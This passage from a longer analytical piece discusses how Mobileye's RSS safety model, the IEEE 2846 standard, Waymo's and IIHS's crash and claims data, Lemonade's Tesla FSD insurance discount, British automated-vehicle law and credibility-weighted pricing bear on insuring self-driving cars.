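RSS suits a negligence rule unusually well because Mobileye designed it as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. It defines a reasonable distance numerically and in advance, while courts normally decide after a crash whether a driver kept one. A legislature could make conformity with RSS an affirmative defense, and a manufacturer could use the car's log to show that the car had kept its distance and braked on time.

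Blame under RSS can differ from legal blame, however. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 9 meters per second squared because a child has run into the road. The rear car, following at 40.4 meters, needs 43.2 meters to be sure of stopping in time, so it may hit the front car. Under RSS the front driver is at fault for braking harder than B, but a court would probably not blame the driver for trying to save a child.

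B therefore has to be chosen carefully. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it could stop instantly, and the gap in the example would grow to 65.4 meters. With B = 6, the gap would be only 32 meters. A manufacturer that could set B itself could choose a low value, let its cars follow more closely, and still have a valid proof, much as the bookkeeping firm could qualify for relief with a trivial proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

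A broad defense based on RSS would excuse the manufacturer even when a sensor fault caused the crash. A legislature could avoid this by also requiring the manufacturer to show that the car perceived the road correctly.

### From RSS to IEEE 2846

Mobileye's parent company, Intel, helped bring these ideas into an industry standard, IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022. Intel's Jack Weast had chaired the working group for more than two years, and Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo then took over as acting chair (IEEE, 2022).

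IEEE 2846 doesn't require RSS or any other formula. It lists assumptions about how other road users may reasonably behave, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and requires developers to consider them in their safety models. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing values for these assumptions. According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's page, IEEE 2846 excludes errors in perception and prediction and "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". A firm could therefore conform to the standard without proving that its cars are safe.

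No regulator, court or insurer appears to have reduced liability or premiums because a car conforms to RSS or IEEE 2846. As with AI agents, an insurer can't easily tell what share of claims a proof would prevent. For cars, that share depends on how often crashes result from bad driving decisions rather than from sensor errors or other drivers. The cost of a proof is a smaller problem and is unlikely to explain the lack of reductions, since a $10 million proof used in a million cars would cost $10 per car.

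### The Waymo claims record

Waymo took the other approach and worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, to compare its insurance claims with those of human drivers. In their first study, Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

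| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against 2018–2021 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88 percent | 86 percent |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92 percent | 90 percent |

The last column compares Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models, many of which have features such as automatic emergency braking. This comparison answers the objection that Waymo's cars might be safer only because they are new. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, introduced it.

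There were only two injury claims, and both were still open when Waymo published the results. If claims occur at random, a count of two is consistent with a true average of about 0.2 to 7.2, so the reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 72 to 99 percent. Even 72 percent would be impressive. Waymo has an interest in the result, although Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as an unpaid partnership. The article also notes that the cars drove only in cities, while rural roads have a disproportionate share of fatal crashes.

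In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, published a more independent comparison. It counted crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million driverless miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers. Its overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage.

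Waymo's own latest figures, which run to June 2026, cover 271.3 million miles and show 82 percent fewer injury crashes. They count crashes regardless of fault rather than insurance claims. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out freeways and that it almost never snows where the cars operate.

### Lemonade's discount

The insurer Lemonade has gone further and cut its prices. In January 2026 it launched a policy for Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers and brakes while a human supervises. CollisionWeek's *Lemonade Launches Autonomous Vehicle Insurance With 50% Rate Reduction for Tesla FSD* (2026) reports that the rate per mile falls by about half while FSD is on. The policy was first available in Arizona and Oregon, and *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Colorado was added in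 June. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the policy to Teslas with older hardware.

The total saving is smaller than 50 percent because customers also pay a base rate. In a hypothetical case, a driver pays $50 a month plus 6 cents a mile and uses FSD for 700 of 1,000 miles. The bill falls from $110 to $89, or 19 percent. Tesla's own insurance arm offers up to 10 percent off certain coverages to drivers who use FSD for more than half their miles.

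Lemonade bases the discount on driving data, not a proof of safety. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut* explains that Tesla gives Lemonade access to the car's computer, so the insurer can tell which miles FSD drove, which software version the car was running and how accurate its sensors were. Co-founder Shai Wininger said the 50 percent discount reflected the improvement "of you as a driver using this technology", not the safety of the software by itself. He also promised further price cuts as FSD becomes safer. American safety regulators were investigating FSD at the time over reports that it ran red lights and turned into opposing traffic.

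*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently. Safety-conscious drivers may be more likely to buy FSD, in which case some of the lower risk comes from the driver. Lemonade can partly check this by comparing the same driver's miles with and without FSD, but drivers may use FSD mostly on easier roads.

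### Who pays in Britain

British law gives insurers a direct interest in the safety of self-driving software. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, who need not prove negligence. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver.

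The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for approving self-driving cars. Each car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the government for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The government must set safety principles intended to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It has planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

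Neither Act gives credit for a formal proof. A log showing that the car obeyed RSS would not defeat a victim's claim against the insurer, because careful driving alone is no defence to that claim. The log might later help the insurer recover money from the other driver, and a manufacturer could use it to resist a claim that its software was defective. The victim can therefore be paid first, while companies that can afford experts argue over blame afterwards.

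### Rare disasters

Claims records are most useful for common crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles an hour, that is one fatal accident in 30 billion miles. Driving 30 billion miles without one would not be enough evidence, because a car that only just met the target would have about a 37 percent chance of doing the same. For 95 percent confidence, the cars would need to drive about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

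Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, reaching even 30 billion miles would take roughly 150 years. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still lacks the mileage to report fatal crashes separately, though it reports 95 percent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

The RSS proof does not depend on miles driven, because it covers every combination of speeds and distances in its formulas. But the worst accidents might have causes that the formulas leave out, such as a hacker taking over a fleet or a bad update reaching all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 robotaxis at once. An insurer has neither a proof nor a useful claims record for these accidents, so it would have to limit its cover or charge for the uncertainty.

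A firm may also find a danger before it leads to any claims. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, federal data showed no Waymo incidents there involving freeway construction. An insurer relying only on claims would have had no reason to object to the service.

### New software and new cities

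A software update can make an old claims record misleading. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a new risk that may still resemble earlier ones. Jang uses credibility theory, the method by which insurers blend a customer's own record with the average for a larger group:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate

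Z rises from 0 toward 1 as the customer's own record grows. Waymo's reported crash rate in Phoenix was 2.90 per million miles, compared with 5.59 across four cities. With Z at 0.455, the estimate for Phoenix is 4.37. Waymo had driven far less in Austin, so Z was 0.115 there, and the estimate is 6.12 even though the reported rate was 10.15. These counts include minor collisions, so they are not forecasts of insurance claims.

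Predictions for new places are much less certain. For Boston, Jang's fuller model gives a median of 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 8.28. The median is lower than the rate in any of the four cities Waymo already serves, and an insurer would also want to know why. Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether the model's matching of similar cities improves its predictions.

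A proof can carry over to an update more easily. Like the verified sandbox, an RSS component between the driving software and the brakes could limit what any new version can do. The manufacturer would need to check that the component and its connections still work, but would not need to collect billions of miles again. Sensors can change too. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports, citing company figures, that Waymo's sixth-generation system has about 42 percent fewer sensors than the fifth. A proof about following distance would still hold after that change, but the manufacturer would have to test again whether the car measures the distance correctly.

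An insurer could use both kinds of evidence when it prices an update. If the new version passes the RSS check, the insurer might keep an existing discount for crashes caused by driving decisions, but wait for test results before lowering the price of covering sensor failures. It would need claims sorted by cause, which is part of what the mutual insurers are asking for.
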